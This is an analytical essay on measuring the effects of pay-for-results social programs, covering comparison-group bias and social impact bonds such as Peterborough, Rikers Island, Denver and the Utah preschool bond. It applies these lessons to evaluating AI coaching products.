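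An experiment with 445 psychology students shows that a comparison without a randomized control can come close to the randomized result even when people choose their own program. A lottery decided which students would be randomly assigned to a short course in mathematics or vocabulary and which could choose. The mathematics course raised test scores by an estimated 4.0 points among students assigned at random and 5.0 among those who chose. The researchers had asked students beforehand how much they liked or feared mathematics and had tested their ability. Adjusting for these measures brought the estimate for those who chose down to between 3.6 and 3.9, while adjusting only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity left it at 4.8. Asking a few questions about motivation improved the estimate more than using a better statistical method did. However, the course was short, and people probably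 choose between mathematics and vocabulary for simpler reasons than those that lead them to seek help with their lives.

### How large the errors are, and whether they apply to AI

For each program, the table shows how much of the claimed effect its randomized trial did not support. It includes the AI chatbot for people getting over a breakup because that trial reported improvement for both the chatbot's users and the control group.

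| Program | Weaker baseline | Share of the claimed effect that was error |
|---|---|---|
| Camden, readmissions | Own past | All |
| Illinois, medical spending | Non-participants | All |
| Job training, men's earnings | Own past | 71% |
| Breakup chatbot, about a month | Own past | 74% |
| Facebook ads, final steps | Unexposed users, machine learning | 79% |
| Facebook ads, final steps | Unexposed users, matching | 92% |

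The Facebook figures come from median estimates. The errors in these cases are probably larger than average, since a weak comparison that turns out roughly right attracts less attention. In every case, though, the factors that led people into the program also predicted how they would do without it. When the true effect is small, even modest selection of this kind can create a bias larger than the effect. That is a serious concern for AI coaches, whose measured effects have mostly been small.

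The results from comparing people with their own past apply best to AI coaches. People enter hospital programs, job training and chatbot conversations at a low point, and in all three cases most or all of the apparent gain also showed up in the control group. A payer can expect most or all of an AI coach's apparent gain to appear without the coach too.

The error in comparing users with non-users is harder to predict because it can go either way. People who sign up for a coach may be struggling, as LaLonde's trainees were, which could make a useful coach look harmful. Or they may be unusually determined to improve, like the employees who joined the wellness program, which would make a useless coach look good. Comparing frequent users with people who soon quit most resembles the Illinois error and will probably overstate the coach's benefit. In the British trial, comparing people who did and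 didn't follow GPT-4o's advice would have overstated its benefit in much the same way.

The sizes of the errors in job training and advertising don't transfer to AI coaching. LaLonde deliberately compared trainees with a cross-section of the country, which no sensible analyst would do with people in distress, and a lift in purchases has no clear equivalent on a well-being scale. Facebook's experience is still discouraging, because an AI company's usage logs may be as detailed as Facebook's data and just as incomplete. Facebook had the advantage of running the software that chose who saw each ad, whereas people choose a coach themselves, often for reasons that no log contains.

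Users may tell the coach those reasons in their first conversation, which could make the Mexican and student results more relevant. But the company has no such conversations with non-users, so an evaluator would have to ask both groups the same questions at the same time. A placebo test on several months of earlier scores would detect lasting differences between the groups, but not a recent turning point.

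A payer who wants to use a cheap comparison for most clients could first test it against a randomized holdout for some of them. If the two estimates agree, the cheap one becomes more credible for similar clients. The payer would need to repeat the check whenever the company changes its advertising, since that changes who signs up.

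## Social impact bonds paid against a comparison group

Since 2010, some governments have tied payment for social programs to results measured against a comparison group, through contracts called social impact bonds, or pay for success in the United States. Private investors fund a service, and a government or donor repays them with a return if the service achieves agreed outcomes. Many of these contracts count outcomes without using a comparison group. The ones that pay only for improvement over a comparison group are the closest thing so far to a real test of paying providers for their measured effect.

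### How a target becomes a payment

*Evaluating Development Impact Bonds* (Drew and Clist, 2015) describes six parties to a social impact bond. An investor gives money to an intermediary, which hires service providers to help a target group. A validating agency checks the results and reports them to the outcome payer, which then pays the investor. The providers get their money in advance, so the investor bears most of the risk that the service fails. If the outcome payer is a donor rather than a government, the contract is called a development impact bond.

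A social impact bond isn't much like an ordinary bond. In the first one, at Peterborough prison in England, investors could lose everything or earn up to 13% a year, and they couldn't easily sell their stake. Drew and Clist think anyone considering it purely as an investment would have been disappointed. Most of the investors were charitable trusts and foundations.

Contracts usually set a minimum effect below which the government pays nothing, payments that rise above that point, and a cap. In an early draft paper, Feller and Liebman (2014), in *The Economics and Econometrics of Social Impact Bonds*, explain that the government wants a threshold high enough to rule out luck, while investors want a lower one or a better return. A project summary, *Denver Social Impact Bond Initiative*, gives the payment scale that Denver used for reducing the time homeless people spent in jail:

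| Reduction in jail days | Payment to investors |
|---|---|
| Less than 20% | Nothing |
| 20% | $3.2 million |
| 30% | $4.8 million |
| 65% or more | $6.13 million |

Each percentage point between 20% and 30% is worth $160,000, and each point above 30% is worth $38,000. The jump at 20% is much larger, so a tiny difference in the estimate could decide whether investors got $3.2 million or nothing. A flat price avoids such jumps. For example, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, agreed to pay $75 for each day by which a program for homeless families shortened children's time in foster care, compared with a randomized control group.

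### Peterborough and its matched prisoners

The Peterborough bond funded the One Service, in which caseworkers and volunteers helped men serving sentences of less than 12 months, starting before release and continuing for up to a year afterwards. Taking part was voluntary. Investors committed £5 million, although the project didn't use all of it, according to Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017). The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund agreed to pay if reconvictions fell by 10% in any one cohort of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5% overall. They counted every reconviction in the year after release, so the service could earn credit for a man who was reconvicted twice instead of five times.

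In *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) used propensity scores to match 936 men from the first cohort with 9,360 men released from other prisons. The contract covered all eligible men, whether or not they accepted help, so the service could not improve its result by working only with easy cases. The assessors chose the comparison group without seeing anyone's reconvictions, which kept them from favoring either side.

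The first cohort of Peterborough men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, against 155 in the matched group, according to the Ministry of Justice. That 8.4% reduction was too small for an early payment, and the second cohort's 9.7% reduction also fell just short. But the Ministry's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* reports a combined reduction of 9.0%, which was enough for the investors to get their money back. Barrow Cadbury Trust, one of the investors, put their return at just over 3% a year in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* (2017).

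Other baselines gave very different answers for the first cohort:

| Baseline | Estimated reduction in reconvictions |
|---|---|
| Peterborough's own past (interim) | 11% |
| Own past, adjusted for the national trend (interim) | 23% |
| Matched prisoners, official result | 8.4% |
| Matched prisoners, attempted replication | 2.6% |

The first figure comes from a government press release, *Payment by results prison pilot continues to show falls in reoffending*. An 11% reduction would have triggered the early payment. The second figure comes from Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond has slashed reoffending rates, says MoJ*, and covers only six months of reoffending.

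Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, reports that he and a colleague could not reproduce the official result, although they didn't have the original computer code and the difference could be due to chance. If the official figure had been the last one, 2.6%, the two cohorts would have averaged about 6% and the investors would have lost their money.

The estimated reduction also depended on how the evaluators defined the sample. The first evaluation counted a man as treated if he left Peterborough at any time during the period. A man released from another prison who reoffended and then served a short sentence at Peterborough therefore moved from the comparison group to the treated group. Such men tend to be reconvicted more often, so for the second cohort the evaluators used each man's first release. In a separate analysis with a slightly different set of prisons, Dorsett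 found that this change raised the second cohort's estimated reduction from 6.7% to 12.7%, taking it above the 10% threshold.

Much of this is noise. The standard error for one cohort was about 5 percentage points, which implies about 3.6 for the two combined. A service with no effect would pass the 7.5% threshold only about one time in 50, so the government was well protected against paying for one. But a service that cut reconvictions by 9% would fail about a third of the time, so investors risked going unpaid even if the service worked.

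The comparison may also be biased. The assessors had earlier tested their method on men released in 2008, before the One Service existed. The Peterborough men averaged 1.64 reconvictions and their matches 1.71, a gap of 4%. Jolliffe and Hedderman call these figures similar, and the gap may well be due to chance, but it is about half the size of the effect they later credited to the service. The One Service probably helped somewhat, though the evidence is weaker than the payout suggests.

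### Rikers Island and its historical comparison

New York City launched the first US social impact bond in 2012. It funded group therapy for 16- to 18-year-olds in the Rikers Island jail to keep them from returning. Goldman Sachs agreed to lend $9.6 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies guaranteed $7.2 million of it. The city would repay the loan if the program cut the days participants spent back in jail over the next year by at least 10%.

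Parsons, Weiss and Wei (2016), in *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*, describe an early attempt to randomize. The evaluators assigned teenagers to housing units with or without the therapy, but the jail moved about 40% of them to other units for reasons of space and security. The evaluators gave up on the trial and matched the 2013 participants with teenagers who had been in the jail between 2006 and 2010. To allow for changes in policing and crime, they also tracked 19-year-olds, who were too old for the program:

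| Average days back in jail within a year | 2006–2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 18 | 32.8 | 37.2 | +13.4% |
| Age 19 | 26.8 | 28.9 | +8.0% |

If the younger group had followed the 19-year-olds' trend, they would have spent 32.8 × 1.08 = 35.4 days back in jail. They spent 37.2 days, which is 5.1% more, but chance could explain the difference.

The matching had weaknesses. For example, the jail identified 41% of the 2013 group as needing mental health services, compared with 23% of the earlier group, partly because its procedures had changed. Two teenagers with the same entry in their records might therefore have been quite different. But the estimate would have to be wrong by about 15 percentage points for the program to have earned its payment.

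By the time the program ended in August 2015, Goldman Sachs had put in $7.2 million, according to MDRC's *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*. The bank lost $1.2 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies covered the other $6 million. A fourth year would have doubled the bank's loss to $2.4 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *The Prison Reform Fail That Shocked the Social Impact Bond Market*.

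MDRC, the nonprofit that managed the program, fairly argues that the bond worked because taxpayers didn't pay for a failure. About 85% of the teenagers in the evaluation had attended at least one session, so the program would have counted as a success under a contract that paid for attendance.

### Two Dutch counterfactuals

A contract can specify a counterfactual that is then badly miscalculated. In *Why is Impact Measurement Abandoned in Practice?*, Hevenstone, Fraser and colleagues studied five European bonds for employment programs. In one Dutch case, a company used 40 years of records to predict how long each participant would otherwise have stayed on benefits, and the payment depended on how much sooner they left. The auditors then combined the model's numbers incorrectly. For one type of client, they predicted 1,390 days on benefits instead of 80, so a client could stay on benefits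 for three years and still seem to have left early. Hevenstone and colleagues think the mistake may have guaranteed the investors the maximum payment.

The second Dutch bond compared its clients with other people on welfare in the same town. The comparison group was better educated and had spent less time on benefits, and nobody adjusted for this, so the comparison was biased against the program. It still showed a large reduction in time on benefits.

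### Denver's lottery for housing

In 2016 Denver began offering supportive housing, which combines a permanent rent subsidy with intensive services, to homeless people who had been arrested at least eight times in three years. There were more eligible people than places, so a lottery decided who was referred. The Urban Institute, a US research organization, compared 363 people who were referred to the program with 361 who got the usual services:

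| Outcome | Effect of referral, per person |
|---|---|
| Days of housing assistance, 3 years | 560 more |
| Days in jail, 3 years | 38 fewer (27%) |
| Arrests, 3 years | 4 fewer (40%) |
| Emergency department visits, 2 years | 6 fewer (40%) |
| Visits to detox facilities, 3 years | 4 fewer (65%) |

The contract paid for two of these results but used the control group to calculate only one of the payments. For housing, the city paid $15.12 for each day a participant was housed and not in jail, once that person had spent a year in housing. This rule also paid for people who would have found a home anyway. Without the trial, the city would have had to guess how many there were. The trial suggests there were few, since people in the program got much more housing help than the control group.

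The city used the payment scale above for jail days. It paid investors $4.5 million for housing and $5.1 million for jail days, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *Denver Housing Program So Successful, Federal Government Offers Millions to Expand It*. They had invested $8.6 million, so they made about $1 million.

The jail payment is larger than the trial's main result would justify. At $160,000 a point, a 27% reduction earns $4.3 million, while $5.1 million corresponds to a reduction of about 38%. This is probably because the contract paid for the effect on people who moved in, who were only 79% of those referred. Dividing 27% by that share gives 34%, and the figure would be higher still if the people who moved in would otherwise have spent less time in jail than those who didn't. Both percentages can be correct, but the payments they produce differ by about $800,000.

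### Randomized contracts in South Carolina and India

A much larger trial in South Carolina had a worse result. It enrolled 5,670 low-income, first-time mothers and offered two thirds of them regular home visits from a nurse through a program called Nurse-Family Partnership. Results published in 2022 showed that 26.9% of the mothers offered visits had an adverse birth outcome, such as a premature baby, compared with 26.1% of the control group. The contract also had a payment measure based on how many clients lived in high-poverty areas, which the program could do well on without helping anyone.

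The Educate Girls bond in Rajasthan, India, used both kinds of measure too. The UBS Optimus Foundation invested, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay for results. Four fifths of the payment depended on how much more children learned than children in randomly chosen control schools. The rest depended on how many out-of-school girls enrolled, with no control group. Over three years, learning gains reached 160% of the target and enrollment reached 116%. The investor earned 15% a year, the most the contract allowed, so part of the learning gain brought no payment.

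### One measured effect for a whole package

A comparison group measures the effect of the funded package as a whole, so the parties have to negotiate how to divide the credit. At Peterborough, six organizations delivered the One Service, and Center for Global Development's *Peterborough SIB Results Are In* (2014) credits the reduction in reoffending to the package of services. The intermediary paid the organizations out of the investors' money, so their fees depended on what they negotiated, not on an estimate of what each had contributed.

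Denver's package also had several funders. The bond mainly paid for services, while state and federal vouchers paid the rent, tax credits helped pay for new buildings, and Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes, covered some of the care. Mission Investors Exchange puts the federal contribution at $15.2 million, compared with $8.7 million from the investors. The trial can't show what the services would have achieved without the apartments. If the services and the apartments were both indispensable, each would have a removal credit of all 38 jail days and a Shapley value of 19.

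Denver paid investors for the whole reduction, and the agencies that paid the rent got no share of the payment. The $5.1 million is therefore not an estimate of what the investors' money achieved. The city didn't necessarily overpay, because it agreed to the price knowing that others would fund the housing. The investors agreed to give the two service providers part of their $1 million return.

Governments also have to divide the savings. The Urban Institute's figures show how much the answer depends on whose budget one looks at:

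| Per participant, per year | City of Denver | All levels of government |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, depending on the provider | $3,975 to $4,972 | $12,078 to $15,484 |
| Savings on jail, emergency care and other services | $3,733 | $6,876 |
| Share of the cost recovered | 75% to 94% | 44% to 57% |

The program saves the city nearly as much as it costs the city, mostly because other governments pay for the housing. Feller and Liebman discuss the opposite problem, in which an agency spends too little on prevention because the savings go to somebody else.

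Denver's follow-up contract, Housing to Health, tries to deal with this by having the city and the federal government each pay for results they value. The city repays investors for stable housing and reductions in jail time, while the US Treasury pays the city if federal health spending falls, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Denver Evaluation Report July 2025* (2025) explains. The Denver Foundation's *Report Shows Good Results in Denver's Pay for Success Housing Model* (2024) lists $11.75 million from six private funders and up to $5.5 million from the Treasury.

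The 2025 evaluation covered housing stability over the first ten quarters. It led to a payment of $793,427, which brought the total to about $1.36 million, according to Hoodline's *Denver's Housing to Health Program Triggers $793K Payout* (2025). These payments show that people stayed housed, but not yet that the program affected jail time or health spending.

Other providers can also change the comparison group. The Peterborough assessors left out Doncaster prison because it was running its own payment-by-results scheme. A national reform of probation then extended supervision and support to short-sentence prisoners everywhere. Webster (2017) points out that this made it impossible to judge the bond against a control group. The government stopped paying for results and instead paid a fee for the help given to the third cohort.

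### What a comparison costs

Building a comparison group takes time, even without randomization. At Peterborough, agreeing on the sample and collecting the data took 11 months. The Ministry of Justice and Social Finance UK, the nonprofit that had raised the investment, disagreed about which men the service had helped or should have helped. Despite having a stake in the result, Social Finance UK also supplied missing records, without which 30 of the 936 men would have been left out.

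A comparison can also fail after the money for it has been spent. A randomized trial of a program for people leaving jail in Ventura County, California, produced unusable data because Covid-19 had changed both the services and the policies around them. Social Finance, a US nonprofit, cites this trial in arguing that the evaluation should suit the project. It adds that staff in a trial may have to turn away eligible people after describing the service to them, which can discourage others from applying. In its Massachusetts project, two of the job programs had only 100 to 250 participants over three years, too few for a useful control group.

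As a compromise, Social Finance suggests that a contract could pay for early results, such as enrollment, while a trial is still running, or pay for simple outcomes while a separate trial tests whether the program works. The second option gives investors a quicker answer and still produces evidence, but the government may pay for a program that its own trial shows doesn't work. *Balancing evidence and risk* (2016), from the British Social Finance, similarly proposes a pragmatic approach to a debate it calls increasingly polarized, particularly in the United States.

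Feller and Liebman's draft offers a way to decide how much evaluation is worth paying for. Suppose a pilot costs C and its evaluation costs E. With probability p the pilot produces benefits worth B, and otherwise it produces nothing. If it succeeds, the government expands it to S times its original size, and δ discounts the value of that later expansion. The expected net value is

pB − C − E + pδS(B − C)

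A $10 million pilot with a one in four chance of producing $20 million of benefits, plus a $1 million evaluation, would by itself lose $6 million on average. But if success would lead to an expansion worth $100 million after discounting, the chance of expanding adds $25 million, making the whole plan worth $19 million. A government that would never expand the program would not gain that $25 million, so it would have much less reason to pay for a rigorous trial.

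This supports proportionate evaluation for a small local service. Drew and Clist put the planned size of the Educate Girls bond at $238,000, and a good trial could easily cost more. But an AI coach that works for 1,000 people can be offered to a million at little extra cost, so finding out whether it works is unusually valuable.

Hevenstone and colleagues are more skeptical of doing without a comparison. They argue that governments waste public money when they pay investors more than the interest on a government bond without evidence that the investors' financing made a difference. In all five contracts they studied, the parties said they wanted to measure impact, but none of the contracts produced a sound estimate. Cost and difficulty were part of the reason, but politicians also wanted a success to announce, partners expected to work together again, and many people were more interested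 in proving that such bonds could be arranged than in testing one program.

In the Swiss case, the government planned a randomized trial of a job program for refugees, then canceled it and enrolled the control group as well. There was a decent reason for this, since more refugees got well-funded help. But the contract paid for fixed numbers of participants and jobs, so the extra people also made its targets easier to reach. Hevenstone and colleagues calculate that the program would not have counted as a success without this and other changes.

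At Peterborough, a baseline drawn from its own past would have triggered an early payment that the matched comparison did not. In Denver, randomizing was more rigorous than matching and probably also simpler, because the city already had more applicants than apartments and could count jail days from official records.

Even Denver's trial did not measure what investor financing added. It compared supportive housing with the usual services, not with the same program paid for directly by the city. The investors earned about $1 million for financing the program. Hevenstone and colleagues found that none of their five cases measured the effect of investor financing either. The Urban Institute now says that Denver could fund part of the services directly, and the city has begun to do so.

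## Social impact bonds and similar contracts paid on recorded outcomes

Denver used its control group to calculate payments for the reduction in jail days, but for housing it counted the days people spent housed. Most British social impact bonds only count outcomes. The government pays when a client is recorded as having found a home or a job, even if the client would have found one anyway. These contracts are quicker and cheaper to set up than those with a comparison group, and some fund useful services, but the recorded outcomes are poor evidence of what the provider caused.

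Economy, Carter and Airoldi, in *Have we ‘stretched’ social impact bonds too far?*, examined 114 bonds, all those launched in the UK and the US from 2010 to 2020. They worked from contracts, evaluations and press releases. For 68 projects the public documents weren't detailed enough, so they also asked seven people who worked in the field, including investors and providers. They then classified each project by how much of the payment depended on outcomes and by how the parties checked those outcomes. They had enough information to do this for 108:

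| How the parties checked outcomes | UK (81 projects) | US (27 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 0% | 59% |
| Comparison group without randomization | 2% | 11% |
| No comparison group of the same period | 98% | 30% |

In the UK, 54% of projects only confirmed afterwards that the outcome had happened, and another 43% compared it with the clients' own past or with an earlier group. Every project in both countries tied at least half of its payments to outcomes, so the countries differ mainly in what they accept as proof.

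The UK government's *Guidance on developing a Social Impact Bond* calls an estimate of the counterfactual best practice and warns that a historical baseline can mislead when conditions change. In its example, a service's effect grows every year but appears to shrink when measured against a historical baseline, because the baseline doesn't reflect later changes that affected everyone. In 2016 the government launched the Life Chances Fund to expand the use of bonds and build evidence of what works, but a count of outcomes alone can't provide that evidence.

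### Rate cards

British departments have used rate cards since 2011. A rate card is a fixed list of the maximum prices the government will pay per person for each outcome, such as a qualification or a job. The government pays for each recorded outcome without using a comparison group.

Economy and colleagues suggest that the government may have cared more about reducing transaction costs than paying for measured effects. One rate card can cover a whole group of contracts, so officials don't have to negotiate each from scratch. Early payments can also fund later work, so investors can put up less money at the start. Because British projects are much smaller on average than American ones, a trial would take a larger share of their budgets.

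A government can lower the price it pays per outcome to allow for clients who would have succeeded anyway, but this only partly works. Suppose a job is worth £3,000 to the government, and 40 of every 100 clients would find one without help. A good provider raises that to 50, so its effect is worth £30,000. At £600 per recorded job, the government pays £30,000. But a provider that achieved nothing would still collect £24,000, and the good provider would earn only £600 for each extra job worth £3,000.

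Investors in social impact bonds rarely lose money. Economy and colleagues cite a review of 50 completed bonds worldwide, 48 of which achieved their outcomes and repaid their investors. Success rates are usually lower in good trials of social programs, though nearly all of these programs may have worked. If investors get paid whether or not the service makes a difference, they take on little of the risk that justifies their return.

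### The Utah preschool bond

In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend $7 million to expand preschool for low-income children around Salt Lake City. The plan was to repay them out of savings on special education. Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, in *Investing in Our Future*, describe how the contract worked. (Innocenti was the program's evaluator, and Terpstra works for United Way of Salt Lake, which managed it.)

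Each child took the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test on entering preschool, at age 3 or 4. The contract classed children as high risk if they scored at least two standard deviations below the national average. About 3% of American children score that low, but 19% of those in the program did. The investors earned a payment for every year from kindergarten to sixth grade in which a high-risk child did not receive special education. The payment was 95% of the extra money that Utah gives schools for a special education pupil, or about $2,477 per child per year for the first group.

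Of the 595 children in the first group, 110 counted as high risk, and only one of those needed special education in kindergarten. Bellwether's *‘Stone Soup,’ Pre-K Edition* (2015) reports that the investors received nearly $270,000 and were probably overpaid. The Hechinger Report quotes Robert Pianta, an education researcher at the University of Virginia, calling the success rate "unusually high". Meehan's *Pre-K Program Attracts Investors Out for Returns* (2013) reported that Steve Barnett, who directed a national institute for preschool research, had warned before the program began that its projections didn't fit the wider evidence.

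The experts objected mainly to the baseline. By paying for all 109 children, the contract treated almost every low score as a future special education placement. Dubno and colleagues say the program assumed that 95% of these children would be at risk of school failure and of referral for a special education evaluation. Even if that was right, referral does not always lead to placement, because many children whom schools evaluate turn out not to need special education.

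The first year's payment would have looked very different under other baselines:

| Share of the 110 who would have needed special education without preschool | Placements avoided | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, as the contract implied | 109 | $270,000 |
| 74% | 80 | $200,000 |
| One third | 36 | $90,000 |
| 1% | 0 | $0 |

The 74% comes from a study that Dubno and colleagues cite in support of their method. It is the share of children with similarly low scores on another language test who needed special education in grades 2 to 4. But 34% of the children above the cutoff also needed it, so that sample may have been unusual. The one-third figure is an expert prediction for all the school years, reported in the Center for Global Development's *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact?* Both figures are probably too high for kindergarten, since special education placements in Utah rose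 in later grades.

The result looked even better because the program left some children out of the group used to calculate payments. If parents or staff suspected that a child in the preschool had a disability, and an assessment found that the child needed special education, the program kept the child in class but removed them from that group. There may have been a good reason for this rule, but it excluded the children most likely to count as failures.

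The contract was also much safer for investors than it looks. The first year of preschool cost about $1 million. If none of the 110 children ever needed special education, seven years of payments would total about $1.9 million, so investors would recover their money as long as the children spent just over half of those school years outside special education. Dubno and colleagues' chart of later results shows fewer than 30% of low-income children across Utah in special education in any grade. If preschool had made no difference and 30% of the high-risk children had been in special education each year, payments would still have totaled about $1.3 million. Their true rate without preschool may have been higher, but nobody measured it.

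### What the program's defenders replied

Bill Crim, the president of United Way of Salt Lake, answered the critics with an earlier study of 737 low-income children at the same preschool. Of these, 238 scored very low on a test, but only 11 of the 238 had used special education by the end of third grade. Crim took this as evidence that the preschool had kept the other 227 out of special education. But all 238 attended the preschool, so the numbers would be the same if the test predicted poorly and the preschool had no effect. Crim also objected that critics had compared Utah's low-income children with children of all incomes, and said that local and national experts had approved the method.

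Dugger makes a better point about cheating in *A Second – and Congratulatory – Opinion*. Only the evaluator knew the children's test scores, so the schools that decided on special education couldn't tell which decisions would cost the investors money. This is a strength of the design, but it doesn't help with the baseline. Dugger also cites a reduction of almost 90% in a Pennsylvania preschool program but doesn't say what it was compared with.

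Dugger says that an experiment was not possible in Utah. Dubno and colleagues say, more specifically, that there was no comparison group because the state's records couldn't identify children who had never been to preschool. But the district had a waiting list. If there were more children on it than new places, a lottery would have created a control group. If not, the evaluator could have given the vocabulary test to low-income children in other districts and followed them through school.

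The Center for Global Development defends the contract on different grounds. Good studies elsewhere had already shown that preschool helps, so Utah could reasonably have expanded it without proving the effect again. A rough measure may then be good enough to track progress, especially since state law capped the investors' return at 5 percentage points above the municipal bond rate. Payments for the second group of children stopped when they were in fifth grade, after investors reached their cap of 7.26%.

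I find this the most persuasive defense, but it makes the bond mostly an expensive loan.

 

The loan helped persuade a legislature that had been reluctant to fund preschool at all. By 2023 Utah was spending $12 million a year on it directly. Dubno and colleagues say that expanding access was the real goal and the financial model only a tool. That may be true, but it changes the test of success after the payments were made. Tan, Fraser and colleagues observe in *Widening perspectives on social impact bonds* (2019) that people describe the purpose of these bonds in so many ways that no bond can entirely fail.

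The later data are mildly encouraging. Through second grade, a smaller share of the high-risk children were in special education than of all low-income children in Utah, and from third to sixth grade the rates were similar. This could mean that the program helped children who had started far behind, or that the test had labeled many ordinary children as high risk.

### England's "turned around" families

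After riots in 2011, the British government promised to turn around the lives of 120,000 troubled families in England by 2015. The Troubled Families Programme had a budget of £448 million and paid councils up to £4,000 per family, partly as an upfront fee and partly as a reward for results.

The National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016) sets out the rules for counting a family as turned around. A family qualified if an adult left out-of-work benefits and stayed in work for three or six months, depending on the benefit. It also qualified if the children were attending school regularly, antisocial behavior had fallen by 60% in six months and youth offending had fallen by a third, where those problems applied. Councils did not have to show that the improvement lasted any longer.

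In 2015 the government announced that councils had turned around 116,000 families, more than 98% of the 117,910 it had asked them to work with. That percentage was not a true success rate, because the government had encouraged councils to take on extra families in case some didn't improve, and those failures would not lower the figure. Councils reported their own results. Officials checked whether 2,367 of the claims met the rules and rejected 115, or about 5%, but they did not check whether the program had caused the improvements.

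Bewley, George and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, looked for the program's effects in school, police and benefit records. They used propensity scores to match participants with similar people outside the program, and separately compared families who had started the program with families still waiting to start. A summary from their institute, NIESR's *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, reports no consistent evidence of a significant or systematic effect on work, benefits, school attendance or child welfare.

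Both results could be true, because troubled families often become less troubled without help. Suppose a family averages two antisocial incidents every six months, scattered at random, and comes to the council's attention after a period with five. A 60% reduction means two incidents or fewer, and the family has a 68% chance of that in the next six months without help. If the council can claim after any of three such periods, the chance rises to 97%. Real incidents are less random, so the true figures would be lower, but the council could still collect a lot of money for improvements that would have happened anyway.

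The evaluation doesn't prove that the program was useless, because matching can miss differences between families, and some families in the comparison group presumably had other help. Local Government Lawyer's *Troubled Families programme had "no impact" on outcomes* reports that researchers also found widespread changes in how local services worked, which might take years to benefit anyone. But Rutter points out in *Troubled Families takeaways* that the promised savings did not appear.

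A second phase of the program began in 2015, and its evaluation was more favorable. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* used a matched comparison group and found reductions in the proportion of children in care, in convictions and prison sentences, and in claims for unemployment benefit. The program may have improved, or the newer data may have revealed effects that the first study missed. The Ministry notes that each area designed its own services, so the result is an average over many different kinds of help, and some areas may have achieved nothing.

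### When a comparison came later

The Innovation Fund, a government scheme for disadvantaged young people, paid for ten British social impact bonds. Edmiston and Nicholls (2018), in *Social Impact Bonds*, studied one in Merseyside, which far exceeded its initial targets for school attendance, behavior and a basic vocational qualification. Nearly all the young people interviewed for an evaluation of the fund liked the support they got. Investors in the ten bonds got their money back, but Economy and colleagues report that a later evaluation with a control group found that the projects had not succeeded in helping young people into education or work.

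The likely explanations are that many of the young people would have reached the paid outcomes anyway, or that the outcomes didn't lead to anything more lasting. A better baseline for school attendance would fix only the first problem.

In two London social impact bonds for long-term rough sleepers, only the rough sleeping outcome had a modeled baseline. The other outcomes were simple counts. Edmiston and Nicholls report that the bonds beat some of their targets for stable housing and full-time work but fell short on rough sleeping. The services may still have reduced rough sleeping, and the model may have been wrong. The successes on housing and work are hard to interpret because nobody had estimated how many people would have found a home or a job without the bonds.

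In Essex, a social impact bond funded family therapy to keep children out of residential care, and its results were measured against a historical baseline. The council substantially reorganized its children's services around the same time. Any benefit from the reorganization would therefore be credited to the therapy, even if everyone involved was honest.

### Choosing easy clients

A provider paid per outcome earns most from clients who are likely to succeed anyway. Choosing them is known as creaming, and neglecting the difficult ones is known as parking. Suppose a contract pays £1,000 for each client who finds a job:

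| 100 clients | Jobs without help | Jobs with help | Payment | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to place | 60 | 62 | £62,000 | 2 |
| Hard to place | 5 | 15 | £15,000 | 10 |

The provider would do five times as much good with the second group and earn about a quarter as much.

The Work Programme, Britain's main payment-by-results scheme for long-term unemployed people in the 2010s, paid providers more for helping groups that seemed harder to help. This was meant to prevent creaming (focusing on the clients most likely to find work) and parking (neglecting those least likely to), but researchers still found both. The scheme grouped people mostly by the benefit they claimed, and people on the same benefit can have very different prospects. An adviser can often tell after one interview who is likely to find work. An AI coach could probably make the same judgment from a few conversations,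 and then send more reminders to the clients who were already likely to succeed.

Edmiston and Nicholls warn that investors can add to the pressure. One charity manager described having to "fend off the investors" to protect professional practice. Their interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, but don't show how often providers gave in to it.

A randomized comparison group would reveal creaming if the lottery took place after the provider had chosen its clients. The easy clients in the control group would find jobs too, so the provider would get credit for 2 jobs instead of 62. A matched group might not reveal it, because an adviser's impression of someone's motivation rarely appears in the records. To discourage parking as well, the contract has to count outcomes for everyone eligible, as Peterborough's did, so that neglected clients pull down the average.

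### Claiming other people's results

The Troubled Families Programme had rules for overlapping claims. A council could earn no more than £4,000 per family, even if the children returned to school and a parent also found work. The government expected other public programs to turn around 20,000 of the 120,000 families, so it planned to pay councils for only 100,000. It still asked councils for evidence on the other 20,000, and the announced total of 116,000 must have included many of them.

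The rules were weaker where one program led into another. A council could earn £100 to £300 when a parent volunteered for the Work Programme. If the parent then found a lasting job, the Work Programme's contractor could earn a payment too. Neither payment depended on an estimate of how much the council or the contractor had contributed.

The Utah contract gave the preschool's investors the whole payment for each year a child did not receive special education, up to their cap. A first-grade teacher who helped a child catch up could earn the investors another $2,477, but had no claim to the money.

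A comparison group would have removed the effect of ordinary teaching, but not the effect of any extra help the preschool arranged, such as a hearing test.

### Choosing the moment and the label

Fixing the same measurement date for both groups stops a provider from waiting for a good month, but a comparison group can't show whether improvements disappear after the last measurement. Some people Edmiston and Nicholls interviewed felt abandoned after reaching the paid outcome, and one had relapsed. The bonds' financial models often relied on such outcomes lasting. Utah's contract was better in this respect because the children were checked every year through sixth grade.

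Labels applied at the start or end of a program can inflate its measured result. Utah's vocabulary test made many children look likely to need special education at the start, whether or not anyone intended this. A company selling an AI coach could do the same with a short quiz that classes most new users as at risk of depression, then take credit when they don't become depressed. A comparison group that took the same quiz would reveal the exaggeration, because most of its members wouldn't become depressed either.

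Relabeling pupils at the end is harder to catch. If a school stopped using the term "special education" for the preschool's former pupils but kept using it for everyone else, the comparison would show a large and entirely false effect. Utah prevented this by withholding the test scores from the schools. A payer needs to withhold such information as well as use a comparison group, because the comparison can't correct for changes the provider makes to the record.

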